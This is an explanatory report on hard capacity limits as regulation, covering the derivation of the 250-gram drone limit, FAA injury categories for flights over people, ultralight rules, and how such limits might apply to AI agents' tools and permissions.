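# Hard limits on the physical and action capacity of autonomous systems as a form of regulation

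## What a capacity limit is and how it is meant to limit harm

A capacity limit is a fixed ceiling on a machine's or program's physical properties or actions, such as its weight, its top speed or how much money it can spend. Regulators set such limits for small drones, delivery robots, robots that work beside people and automated trading. Companies have begun to set them for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a goal over several steps. The rationale is that a system too weak to do much harm, however it behaves, needs less supervision than a more powerful one.

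European drone law uses both capacity limits and their main alternative, prior official approval. A hobbyist in the EU may fly a home-built drone of under 250 grams without training, according to *Who issues the remote pilot competency certificate for the 'open' category*, a guidance page from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The flight belongs to the "open" category, which requires no prior authorisation or declaration, according to *Unmanned aircraft*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the regulation. At the other end is the "certified" category, which includes drones that carry passengers. For these flights, an authority must certify the aircraft and its operator and, where applicable, license the pilot.

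A passenger drone crash could kill everyone on board, so the law relies on inspection and training to make one unlikely. Nobody has checked how a home-built drone flies, so it may well crash, and the law relies on that crash doing little harm.

### Limits, operating rules and thresholds

An operating rule governs how, where or when people may use a system and leaves its capacity unchanged. Operating rules and capacity limits can both restrict the same quantity, such as speed. The eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the US drone rules in the government's online code of regulations, forbids pilots to fly a small drone faster than 100 miles per hour. A drone that can reach 120 is lawful under that provision as long as its pilot stays within the limit. Part 103 of the same code covers ultralights, which are very small one-seat recreational aircraft. A powered aircraft qualifies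 only if it is "not capable of more than 55 knots" in level flight at full power. The builder meets this limit through the choice of engine and wing, so compliance does not depend on the pilot's restraint.

Part 103 also caps the ultralight's empty weight at 254 pounds and its fuel capacity at five gallons. In return, the law requires no airworthiness certificate, pilot certificate, medical certificate or registration, even though the ultralight carries a person. Regulators can therefore accept capacity limits in place of other requirements whether or not a machine is autonomous.

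Most regimes combine capacity limits with operating rules. Part 107 defines a small drone as one weighing less than 55 pounds at takeoff and exempts nearly all such drones from the usual aircraft certification procedures. It also sets many operating rules. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight, and the pilot must fly no higher than 400 feet in most places and give way to every other aircraft.

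A hard limit blocks an action, while a soft limit only warns against it or lets somebody override the limit. A prepaid card with $500 on it imposes a hard limit on spending, while a payment app that displays a warning above $500 and lets the user click through imposes a soft one. By this definition, a number in a statute is not a hard limit unless something prevents people from exceeding it. The ultralight's tank is a hard limit because a sixth gallon will not fit, but nothing physically prevents the owner of a light drone from adding weight by taping a camera to it. Presumably that is why Part 107 counts "everything that is on board or otherwise attached" towards the weight. Some cases fall in between. EASA's rules for class C2, drones of under 4 kilograms, require the pilot to stay 30 metres from bystanders but allow 5 metres when the drone's low-speed function is on. That function reduces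 the drone's capacity, but the pilot can turn it off.

A per-unit limit applies to one device, agent or transaction, while an aggregate limit applies to the total for one owner or one period. The 55-pound ceiling is a per-unit limit, so on its own it would allow one person to launch a thousand drones at once. Part 107 separately prohibits anyone from piloting more than one drone at a time.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has proposed a more elaborate aggregate limit in Part 108, a planned rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Under a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, a company could use at most 100 aircraft for package delivery and 25 for agriculture, surveying or civic work, according to *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. Leased aircraft would also count, according to the News/Media Alliance's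 *FAA Releases Drone Rulemaking*, so an operator could not avoid the limit by renting. These figures are still proposals. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since July, with a statutory deadline of 7 December.

Some of these limits are bans on anything above them, while others are thresholds above which further duties apply. The two are easy to confuse because both take the form "under 250 grams" or "no more than 100 aircraft". The difference is in how the rules treat a machine just over the line. In Europe, a factory-made drone in the next class up, C1, which runs to 900 grams, is legal, but its operator has to register and its pilot has to take an online course and pass an exam. An ultralight that weighs 260 pounds is also legal, but it counts as an ordinary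 aircraft and needs the usual paperwork. A delivery company that outgrows the proposed Part 108 permit could apply for an operating certificate, which brings routine FAA surveillance. Part 107's ban on carrying hazardous material, by contrast, has no higher class in which an operator may carry it by taking on further duties.

Strictly speaking, most of the well-known numbers in aviation are thresholds, but they act as limits for anyone who wants the exemption, and many people do. A manufacturer whose customers do not want to take an exam, for example, has to keep its aircraft below the threshold.

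### Kinetic energy

For machines that move, the quantity underneath most of these numbers is kinetic energy, the energy of motion. It equals half the mass times the square of the speed:

E = ½ × m × v²

When mass is in kilograms and speed is in metres per second, the result is in joules (J). American rules often use foot-pounds instead, and one foot-pound is about 1.36 joules.

Kinetic energy rises in proportion to mass but with the square of speed. A 1-kilogram object moving at 5 metres per second carries 12.5 joules. Doubling its mass doubles the energy to 25 joules, but doubling its speed quadruples it to 50. A weight limit alone therefore does not cap energy. A 55-pound drone carries about 25,000 joules at Part 107's top speed of 100 miles per hour, but about 1,560 at 25 miles per hour.

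When a machine hits a person, only part of this energy enters the body. Some of it goes into breaking the machine or stays with it as it bounces off. The part that enters the body, called the energy transfer, is arguably a better predictor of injury than the total, but it is harder to measure.

Researchers linked energy to injury well before drones. *Injuries are not accidents*, a review of injury prevention, credits De Haven's work from 1942 onwards with directing attention to the exchange of energy in a collision. William Haddon, a road safety researcher, later generalised the idea. His *Energy damage and ten countermeasures strategies* treats a class of harms as transfers of energy too large and too fast for a structure to withstand, and sets out ten ways to reduce the losses. Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety* gives the first three: prevent the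 energy from being built up, reduce the amount, and prevent its release. A limit on weight or speed belongs to the second strategy, while pilot training and maintenance mostly serve the third.

### The harm inequality

Regulators seldom write out the reasoning that these rules share, but it comes to an inequality:

total harm ≤ number of units × actions per unit × greatest harm of one action

Suppose a company runs 100 delivery drones, each makes 20 flights a day, and the worst possible flight injures one person. The company cannot injure more than 100 × 20 × 1 = 2,000 people a day. This figure is useless as a forecast because it is far higher than anyone expects. But if the drones are so light and slow that the worst flight causes one bruise, the same calculation gives at most 2,000 bruises a day, and a regulator might accept that without knowing anything else about the company. The calculation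 is helpful only when at least one factor is very small, and for physical machines that factor is nearly always the worst harm a single action can cause.

The inequality does not include probability. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the main international standard on machine safety, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Certification and licensing largely reduce the probability, while a capacity limit limits the severity. This is an advantage with autonomous systems, because often nobody can estimate the probability that one will make a bad decision. But the bound holds only if each factor does, and each rests on an assumption.

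A limit on the number of units works only if someone can count them and stop more from appearing. That is a fairly safe assumption for aircraft, which somebody has to build, buy and store. It is weaker where an owner can split a fleet among several companies, and weaker still for software, which can copy itself at almost no cost.

A limit on actions per unit requires that actions can be counted over a stated period and that nobody can secretly reset the count. A battery or a five-gallon tank enforces the limit crudely, because the machine has to stop to recharge or refuel. A software counter enforces it as long as whoever wants to exceed the limit cannot edit the counter.

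The greatest harm one action can do is the most important figure in this calculation, and it assumes that the regulator has thought of the worst case, such as a drone falling on a motorway rather than a lawn. It also assumes that the harm stops where the action stops. A push of ten joules can knock someone off a ladder, and a limit on the push does not limit the injury from the fall. This report calls such effects amplification, meaning harm that comes through people, machines or money outside the limited system after it has acted. Multiplying the harm of one action by the number of actions further assumes that harms only add up, so that a hundred small actions together do no more than a hundred times the damage of one. AI agents make all of these assumptions less reliable.

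The limits in the proposed Part 108 permits nearly match the terms of the inequality. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), another law firm's summary, lists limits on aircraft weight, fleet size and the population density of the areas below. The weight limit restricts the harm one crash can do, and the fleet limit restricts the number of units. The population density limit is an operating rule that makes a crash less likely to hit anyone without making the drone lighter. The weight limits range from 55 pounds for package delivery to 1,320 pounds for agriculture. A 1,320-pound drone can still harm anyone it falls on, so safety under the agricultural permit presumably depends mostly on the fields being empty.

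### Why regulators like such limits, and the standing objection

One advantage of a capacity limit is that an inspector can check it without understanding how the system makes its decisions. An inspector can weigh a drone on a kitchen scale, for example. Part 103 requires the operator of an ultralight to let the FAA inspect it on request, and the inspection covers its weight, fuel capacity and top speed. This advantage matters much more for a machine controlled by a neural network than for an ultralight, because even the network's makers poorly understand how it works.

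Capacity limits are also attractive because they are robust. A light drone stays light even if its software errs, its owner misuses it or a stranger takes over the controls. For a similar reason, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), an earlier standard in the same series, ranks inherently safe design first among protective measures, ahead of guards and instructions. Properties built into the machine "are likely to remain effective", whereas experience has shown that guards fail or people defeat them, and users do not always follow instructions.

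This argument applies in full to mass and to a motor that cannot produce more power. It applies only partly to a speed cap set in software, because an attacker who can rewrite the steering code can perhaps rewrite the cap as well. The 2025 draft of the ISO standard reflects this concern in new subclauses on remote software updates and cybersecurity. A software limit may still be worth having, but how well it holds depends on how well the software is protected.

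A long-standing objection to capacity limits is that they may measure the wrong thing. Weight is a proxy for harm, and regulators have added rules to cover harms it misses. The FAA's first proposal for light drones over people relied on weight. The FAA's *Final Rule on Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2020) added a ban on exposed rotating parts that would cut skin, because even a very light propeller can do that. In the EU, the operator of a drone under 250 grams does not need to register unless the drone carries a camera and is not a toy. A camera adds only a few grams but creates a privacy risk that does not depend on weight. Part 107 bans hazardous cargo for a similar reason, since a poisonous cargo can weigh the same as a harmless one.

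In each case the regulator kept the number and added a second condition. This is sensible when the harms the number misses are few and known in advance, but it also means that the simple rule, which anyone could check with a scale, was not quite complete. The objection is stronger for systems that can cause more kinds of harm, and a drone can cause far fewer kinds than a general-purpose computer program.

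### What an AI agent is

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an AI agent, but the common design is simple. A model, usually a large language model, reads the instructions and works out what to do next. It can call on tools, which are pieces of software that search the web, edit a file, run code or make a payment. Permissions determine what each tool may access or change, so an agent might be able to read a company's customer database but not alter it. The model picks a step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

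IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the set of actions it can take given its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach the goal. The action-space is an agent's closest equivalent to a drone's weight and speed. A programming agent that can read every file but write to none may diagnose faults with very little supervision, because a wrong diagnosis changes nothing until somebody acts on it. At the other extreme, an agent that operates a computer through the screen and keyboard can do almost anything a person could do at that desk. IMDA also advises organisations to make such limits hard where they can, by blocking a forbidden tool outright rather than only instructing the agent not to use it.

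Language models take in and produce text as tokens, short chunks of characters that are often a word or part of a word. Each step an agent takes uses tokens, and providers commonly charge by the token, so the running total is a rough measure of the agent's work and cost. It is a much rougher measure of harm, because an agent can use a million tokens to summarise old meetings and only a few dozen to delete a database.

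## The 250-gram weight limit for small drones

In October 2015 the US government announced that people who flew drones for fun would have to register them. The FAA asked a task force of 25 companies and associations to recommend which drones were too small to need registration. Its members included the drone makers DJI and Parrot, the retailers Amazon and Walmart, and groups representing airline and private pilots. They met for three days in early November. Later that month the FAA Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) proposed exempting any drone that weighs 250 grams or less at takeoff, payload included. An interim rule from the FAA (2015) brought the exemption into force on 21 December.

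### How the task force reached 250 grams

The members assumed that an object carrying 80 joules has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. They then calculated how heavy a drone would have to be to reach that energy in a fall from 500 feet.

Without air, anything dropped from 500 feet (152 metres) would hit the ground at √(2 × 9.81 × 152) = 54.6 metres per second. Air keeps a light object well below that speed. A falling drone speeds up until the drag on it equals its weight, and from then on it falls at a steady terminal velocity, V:

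m × g = ½ × ρ × S × C × V²

Here m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³) and S is the area the drone presents to the air below it. C is the drag coefficient, which measures how strongly a shape resists moving through air. The task force assumed a drone of 10 by 20 centimetres, so that S is 0.02 m², and a drag coefficient of 0.3. With these values V² = 2,669 × m, and the kinetic energy is:

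E = ½ × m × V² = 1,335 × m²

In this calculation, an impact energy of 80 joules corresponds to a mass of 0.245 kilograms and a speed of 25.6 metres per second. The FAA Registration Task Force gave these as 250 grams and 25 metres per second. The energy rises with the square of the mass because a heavier drone of the same size and shape also falls faster. A 500-gram drone would land with 334 joules, four times as much as a 250-gram one.

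The members then estimated how often such a drone would kill somebody. They supposed that it fails once in 100 flight hours, that it flies over a city with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre), and that a fifth of those people are outdoors and exposed. Multiplying these by the drone's area and the 30% chance of death gives the expected deaths per flight hour:

0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

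The task force estimated that drones would cause about one death in 21 million flight hours. It put the acceptable risk for commercial air transport at about 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and the actual risk in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, at about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The drone estimate was therefore 47 times the airline figure but roughly a thousandth of the general aviation figure, and the task force judged it "reasonably acceptable".

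The area of a person does not affect the result, because the task force's full formula both multiplies and divides by it. In effect, the calculation treats each person as a point on the ground, and the drone kills only if its 0.02 m² outline covers that point. A real head is perhaps 20 centimetres across, and a drone hits it if any part of the two overlaps. Accounting for this enlarges the target to about 0.12 m² and raises the risk sixfold, to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

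### The weakest inputs

The 250-gram limit follows from the 80 joules and the drag assumptions alone. The risk estimate served only as a check afterwards, and almost any small drone would have passed it. Even if the chance of death were 100% instead of 30%, the result would still be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, some 300 times below the general aviation figure.

Stockwell and Schulman (2016) made a similar point in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*. They ran the same kind of formula with optimistic and pessimistic inputs and got estimates from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻² deaths per hour. Most of that range came from factors such as pilot skill and crowding, which have little to do with the drone itself. Both worked for DJI, which had an obvious interest in a higher limit, but their arithmetic is easy to check.

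Their simplest objection was to the drag coefficient. A value of 0.3 is about right for a sports car, but a cube's is about 1, and a quadcopter with four propellers sticking out is probably closer to the cube. With a coefficient of 1, a falling 250-gram drone has only 25 joules of kinetic energy, and a drone would have to weigh about 450 grams to reach 80 joules. If the drone's area is also increased to 0.03 m², that weight rises to 550 grams.

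The task force had also assumed that all of the drone's energy enters the head. Stockwell and Schulman cited preliminary research suggesting that as little as a third does, because a drone tends to rotate on impact, and they arrived at 1.1 kilograms. The formula gives about 950 grams, and the area would have to increase again, to roughly 0.04 m², for it to give 1.1 kilograms. The difference matters little to the argument because both figures are around four times the official one.

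The task force took the 30% figure for 80 joules from a report by MITRE, a US research organisation. Stockwell and Schulman traced the curve behind it back to a 1968 study of casualties in a nuclear war, by way of a British paper on debris from explosions and two American military safety reports. The 1968 researchers extrapolated from data on impacts by objects of less than 10 grams to objects of up to 50 kilograms. They also assumed that a nuclear war would destroy the health care system, so they counted 10% of superficial wounds as fatal.

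The two DJI authors compared this curve with American records of police bean-bag rounds and similar munitions, which carry roughly 160 to 250 joules. The curve predicts death in 80% to 95% of cases at those energies, but the records listed 782 injuries and only eight deaths. The comparison is not quite fair, because the task force's 30% was for a blow to the head and most of the police rounds presumably landed elsewhere. Even so, it is hard to believe that the curve is close to right for drones.

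Other critics thought the task force had been too lenient. According to *A Model of Human Harm from a Falling Unmanned Aircraft* (2016), the task force based its safety goal on a death rate about 100 times higher than the actual rate at which aircraft kill people on the ground, and assumed that very few people were exposed.

The task force's members disagreed about the limit. Some considered 250 grams so low that it would cover toys and damage the credibility of registration, while others wanted no exemption at all. Some pointed out that birds averaging four pounds very rarely cause fatal crashes, although billions of them share the sky with aircraft. The groups representing crewed aviation worried that nobody had data on what happens when a drone hits an aeroplane or enters its engine. The task force left such collisions out of the calculation.

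All members agreed that the number was for registration only, and that the FAA should not base operating restrictions or categories on it unless safety required. The FAA later used it as the weight limit for the lightest category of drones allowed to fly over people. The heavier categories rely on impact limits of 11 and 25 foot-pounds. Other regulators took up the number sooner. As far as Stockwell and Schulman could tell, no aviation rule had used 250 grams before, but within a year it had appeared in EASA's draft rules and in reports of planned rules in Canada and Russia.

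### Weight classes in other jurisdictions

The EU and China combine the weight limit with limits on speed and height, but the US exemption does not. The EU figures in the table come from EASA's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, which sets the requirements a manufacturer must meet to put a class label on a drone.

| Class or exemption | Weight | Top speed | Height above takeoff or ground | Other built-in limits |
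|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU C0 | under 250 g | 19 m/s | 120 m | electric power only |
| EU C1 | under 900 g, or under 80 J passed to the head | 19 m/s | 120 m, or a cap the pilot selects | electric power only |
| EU C2 | under 4 kg | none, but a 3 m/s low-speed mode | as C1 | electric power only |
| EU C3 | under 25 kg | none | as C1 | under 3 m across; electric power only |
| EU C4 | under 25 kg | none | none | no automatic flight beyond basic stabilisation |
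| UK lowest class | under 250 g | 19 m/s | 120 m | as EU C0 |
| US registration exemption (recreational) | 0.55 lb (249.5 g) or less | none | none | none |
| Canada, "microdrone" | under 250 g | none | none | none |
| China, "micro" | under 250 g empty | 40 km/h (11 m/s) | 50 m | low-power, short-range radio; a person can take over at any time |
| Japan, registration exemption | under 100 g | none | none | none |

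The EU's C1 class also uses a limit of 80 joules, but it allows a much heavier drone because it counts only the energy transferred to the head, whereas the American task force counted all the energy of the falling drone. A manufacturer can skip the EU's energy test by keeping the drone under 900 grams. With the corrections that Stockwell and Schulman proposed (a drag coefficient of 1, an area of 0.03 m² and a one-third transfer), a falling 900-gram drone would transfer about 72 joules to the head. This is consistent with the 80-joule limit, though the EU may have arrived at 900 grams another way.

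The EU's speed limit of 19 metres per second applies to level flight, not falls. A 250-gram drone flying at that speed has 45 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 15 at China's limit of 40 kilometres per hour. China's interim regulations on unmanned aircraft, in force since January 2024, are the only rules in the table that also restrict the radio, which limits how far the drone can get from its pilot.

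Japan lowered its threshold from 200 grams to 100 in June 2022. Britain kept the 250-gram class, and its requirements, set out in the UK CAA's *PART 1*, match the EU's. Since 1 January 2026, however, British pilots' duties have started at 100 grams. The change brought an estimated half a million people into the system, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), and they now have to pass an online theory test.

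EASA has drafted a similar change for the EU. Drones over 100 grams would need registration, pilot training and remote identification, a radio signal that broadcasts who operates the drone and where it is. They would also be unable to take off until the operator had entered a valid registration number, so a hard limit in the drone's software would enforce registration. The first changes could apply from mid-2028, and DroneXL does not expect the full framework to be operating before 2031.

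The risk of injury cannot explain the move to 100 grams. By the task force's formula, a falling 100-gram drone carries 13 joules, or about 4 with the more realistic drag coefficient. The European Commission's stated aim, quoted from its plan by DroneLife (2026), is "to strengthen the identification and accountability of drone operations", and an EU official quoted by SpaceWar spoke of linking every drone to an operator. DroneXL objected that hostile operators will not register, which seems right, but registration may still help the police find careless pilots.

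### How manufacturers build to the limit

DJI's Mini series exists because of the 250-gram limit, according to TechRadar's *Is the DJI Mini 5 Pro really a legal nightmare?*. The first of these drones, the Mavic Mini of 2019, weighed 249 grams in most countries. In Japan, which then exempted drones under 200 grams, DJI sold a 199-gram version with a smaller battery, and a company representative confirmed that the cutoff was the reason.

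A bigger battery can put a small drone over the 250-gram limit. Dronedesk's *DJI Mini 3 Pro* lists the drone's weight as under 249 grams, but DJI gives about 290 grams with the optional long-life battery. By the task force's formula, the extra 40 grams raise the energy of a fall from about 83 joules to 112. DJI also sells the Mini 4 Pro in two versions, and EASA lists one as C0 and the other as C1.

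DJI told heise online (*DJI Mini 5 Pro*) that the Mini 5 Pro, released in September 2025, had a design weight of 249.9 grams, give or take 4 grams for manufacturing variation. Many customers who weighed theirs on kitchen scales got 252 or 253 grams. DroneXL (2025) reported that an EASA engineer then confirmed the drone was still C0, because the technical standard allows a 3% tolerance. The effective EU limit for class-marked drones is therefore about 257 grams, but the tolerance does not apply to home-built drones.

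Regulators in the US, the UK and Canada told TechRadar that they allow no tolerance above the 250-gram limit. They hold the owner responsible for the weight of the individual drone, whatever its label. In Britain, a C0 drone that weighs more than 250 grams loses that status even if it still has the sticker. Police officers do not usually carry precise scales, so an extra three grams will probably matter only after an accident, when investigators have a reason to weigh the drone.

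Building drones so close to the limit also discourages protective equipment. Owners usually have to fit propeller guards to meet the US ban on exposed rotating parts over people. The guards count towards the weight, as would extra lights, and would almost certainly take a 249.9-gram drone over the limit. The owner may then have to choose between staying under the limit and protecting people from cuts.

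### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, while the Palisades Fire was burning in Los Angeles, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top floor of a multi-storey car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aeroplane on loan from Quebec, with two crew aboard. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) reports a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing.

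*Drone Pilot Who Crashed into L.A. Fire Bomber in January Sentenced* (Epstein, 2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro and reports damage to the structure inside the wing. That model weighs either just under 249 grams or about 290, depending on the battery. Prosecutors did not say which battery the drone carried, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, does not plan to publish a report, according to *Serious incident Canadair CL-415 C-GQBE, Thursday 9 January 2025* (Aviation Safety Network, 2025). The battery makes little difference to the physics of the collision, but without knowing which one it was, nobody can say for sure that the drone was under the limit.

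Both crew members landed unhurt. The aeroplane was out of service for about four days during a major fire, and repairs cost at least $65,169. Akemann pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour. The judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, which covered the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the grounded aeroplane, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). Epstein reports that the sentence also included 30 days of home detention and 150 hours of community service. Prison is unusual for a misdemeanour, but the judge said the drone could have brought the aeroplane down and that he wanted to deter others.

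The 2015 calculation left out collisions with aircraft, and a weight limit based on falls does little to reduce that danger. The drone's weight and shape determine its speed in a fall, but most of the speed in a mid-air collision comes from the aeroplane. In *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), an article for the US Forest Service, a crew that guides air tankers over fires says it flies at about 150 miles per hour. At that closing speed, a 250-gram drone carries about 560 joules, seven times the task force's threshold, and even a 100-gram drone carries 225.

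A drone can also do harm near a fire without touching anything. When someone sights an unauthorised drone, the fire manager has to stop all air operations, because pilots cannot see it on their instruments and may not spot it in time. Avitt reports 218 sightings over US wildfires in 2025, 184 of them at the two big Los Angeles fires. The earlier national total was 125 over seven years. Each sighting can ground water bombers and medical flights while the fire spreads, regardless of the drone's weight.

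Akemann broke two operating rules: a temporary ban on drone flights near the fires and the requirement to keep the drone in sight. A geofence, software that stops a drone from entering forbidden airspace, might have stopped him anyway. His lawyers told NBC Los Angeles that he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed. One possible weakness, according to DroneXL (2025), is that the drone needs an internet connection before takeoff to learn of a new temporary restriction.

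A few days after the crash, DJI changed its geofence so that its drones would warn pilots about most no-fly zones in the US instead of refusing to enter them, according to AVweb's *Firmware Update Removes Geofencing From DJI Drones*. DJI said this matched a change it had already made in Europe and put responsibility on the operator, where regulators place it. A critic told NBC San Diego that the decision was "truly inexcusable", since the company had the technology to prevent such flights. DJI turned a hard limit into a soft one with a single update, which it could not have done with a limit on the drone's weight.

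In Europe, EASA requires drones in classes C1 to C3 to have remote identification and a function that warns the pilot about restricted airspace, but it requires neither for the lightest class, C0. This exemption makes sense if the main danger is a drone falling on somebody's head, but much less sense near an airport or a wildfire, where a drone could hit an aircraft. China's definition of a "micro" drone is better suited to preventing such collisions because it also limits height, speed and radio range. The Mini 3 Pro is too fast to qualify, at 16 metres per second, and a drone with a short-range radio presumably could not have flown 2.5 kilometres from its pilot.

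### Cameras and cargo

A mini drone's small size makes it safer in a crash, but it also makes the camera harder to notice outside a bedroom window. The EU's registration rule for camera drones makes a voyeur easier to trace but does not stop the drone from filming.

The weight limit helps somewhat against dangerous cargo. The EU's 250-gram limit includes the payload, so a drone that weighs 249 grams cannot lawfully carry any. But the Mini 3 Pro can fly with a battery that adds about 40 grams, so it can presumably lift the same weight in cargo, which is enough of some poisons or explosives to hurt people.

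## Injury limits for drones flown over people

Drones that inspect bridges or film sports matches usually weigh well over 250 grams. Until 2021, a US pilot needed an individual waiver from the FAA to fly any drone over bystanders in the open. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) allowed such flights without a waiver for four categories of drone.

| Category | Requirement | How the owner or maker shows it | Where the drone may fly |
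|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 lb (249.5 g) or less, with everything attached | the pilot weighs it | over people; may linger over crowds only with remote identification |
| 2 | less injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (14.9 J) | an accepted test method and a signed declaration | as Category 1 |
| 3 | less injury than a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds (33.9 J) | as Category 2 | never over crowds; elsewhere, over a closed site where everyone has notice, or passing over people without lingering |
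| 4 | an airworthiness certificate; no energy limit | FAA certification | as its flight manual allows; may linger over crowds only with remote identification |

Drones in the first three categories must also have no exposed blades that would cut skin. Category 3 combines a looser limit on how hard the drone may hit with an operating rule that restricts lingering (hovering, circling or flying back and forth) above people who do not know it is coming.

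### Where the two energy figures came from

In February 2016 the FAA set up an advisory committee on flights over people, which reported less than six weeks later. According to the FAA's (2019) proposed rule, the committee set limits on injury first and derived energy limits from them. It used the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which crash investigators use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). Level 3, "serious", includes a blow to the head that knocks someone out for one to six hours. The committee wanted a Category 2 drone that hit a person to have at most a 1% chance of causing an injury of level 3 or above, and a Category 3 drone to have at most a 30% chance. It assumed that any drone might fail and did not estimate how often.

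The committee also needed a quantity that a laboratory could measure. After a presentation by Transport Canada, it suggested a limit of 12 joules per square centimetre of contact, and thought a quadcopter of four to five pounds could qualify for Category 2. The FAA rejected this unit because the area of contact varies with the drone's shape, its angle and the person's posture. Energy per unit of area also indicates whether an object will penetrate the body, and the FAA was more concerned with blunt injuries.

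The FAA took its figures from the Range Commanders Council, which writes safety standards for US missile test ranges. According to those standards, a falling fragment that transfers 11 foot-pounds to a person has a low probability of causing a serious injury, and one that transfers 25 foot-pounds has a low probability of killing someone. The FAA already used the lower figure for debris from commercial rocket launches.

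The categories changed meaning during the rulemaking. The committee's 1% chance of serious injury became an unquantified "low probability" of serious injury, and its 30% chance of serious injury became a low probability of death. The FAA admitted in 2019 that nobody could tie a specific amount of energy to a likelihood of injury. In the final rule, it also deleted its definition of a casualty, which had relied on the injury scale. A Category 2 drone must now cause less severe injury than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, and the rule gives no percentage for the chance of injury.

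When New York City asked what the figures would mean for infants and elderly people, the FAA replied that the 11 foot-pound limit reflects an average of the risk across different populations. A frail person presumably runs a higher risk than the average.

Many commenters objected to using rocket debris as a benchmark. AUVSI, a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, called the approach "fundamentally flawed", and others complained that the injury assumptions dated from the 1960s. Stockwell and Schulman had made a similar criticism of the 250-gram limit. The FAA agreed that a drone does not behave like a metal fragment and said it had written the limit in terms of injury for that reason. A drone could carry more than 11 foot-pounds of kinetic energy if it did no more harm than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds.

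### The crash tests

When a drone hits somebody, its arms bend, its shell may break and it often glances off. To find out how much this affects injuries, the FAA paid for tests by ASSURE, a university research alliance. According to the FAA, ASSURE ran more than 512 impact tests and simulations between 2015 and 2019, using 16 fixed-wing and multi-rotor drones as well as loose objects and payloads. The weights ranged from 0.75 to 13.2 pounds, and the speeds went up to terminal velocity.

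The team first used crash test dummies to find the threshold for serious but non-lethal injury. It then tested human cadavers and compared the two sets of thresholds. It used blocks of wood to represent the rigid objects in the FAA's limits.

One of the measures was HIC15, a head injury score from car crash testing:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration of the head from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

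The acceleration is in multiples of gravity, and the interval from t₁ to t₂ can be at most 15 milliseconds. Because of the exponent of 2.5, a short, sharp jolt scores much higher than a longer, gentler one. If two impacts give the head the same final speed but the second takes twice as long, its average acceleration is half as large and its score is 2 × (½)^2.5 ≈ 0.35 times the first. A drone that crumples lowers the score by making the impact last longer.

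The FAA's main example was the DJI Phantom 3. In one impact orientation, this drone produces the same head injury score at 130 foot-pounds (176 joules) of kinetic energy as a rigid object does at 11 foot-pounds. At 220 foot-pounds (298 joules), it matches a rigid object at 25. The Phantom can therefore carry nearly 12 times the rigid object's energy at the lower limit and nearly nine times at the higher one. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, 12 times the energy allows about three and a half times the speed for the same mass.

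These ratios come from a single model and describe only the head. ASSURE also found that small changes in the drone's orientation or the point of impact greatly changed the energy transfer, so a test that drops the drone at a favourable angle could make it look much safer than it is. The FAA expects test methods to cover the angles and speeds that are likely after a typical failure.

ASSURE and the FAA drew different conclusions from this work. ASSURE told the agency that the proposed limits were "overly conservative" and left manufacturers unsure how to test against them, and it recommended using the car industry's injury scores directly. The FAA replied that manufacturers could use those scores if they showed that the drone did less harm than the rigid object. This answers the complaint about testing but doesn't explain why the harm done by an 11-foot-pound rocket fragment is the right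 amount to accept. The FAA defended that choice mostly by saying it was consistent with its launch rules.

### Why a 250-gram drone needs no test

The registration task force calculated that a falling 250-gram drone hits at about 25 metres per second with roughly 80 joules of kinetic energy. This is over five times the Category 2 limit and more than double the Category 3 limit, yet the drone needs no impact test.

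Energy transfer accounts for most of this discrepancy. The Category 2 limit of 14.9 joules is the energy a rigid object transfers to the body, while the 80 joules is all the energy the drone carries. According to the FAA, a researcher from the University of Alabama in Huntsville told the 2016 committee that a drone could transfer as little as 38% of its energy under certain conditions. At that rate, the drone would transfer 30 of its 80 joules, still twice the Category 2 limit. With the more realistic drag coefficient of 1, it would carry only about 25 joules at impact and transfer 9.5, well within the limit.

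The Phantom 3 results support the same conclusion. If the same ratio held for a much smaller drone, an 80-joule impact would harm the head about as much as a 7-joule impact from a rigid object. But nobody has to show that the ratio holds for any particular Category 1 drone, and a dense, stiff one could cause more harm than the ratio predicts.

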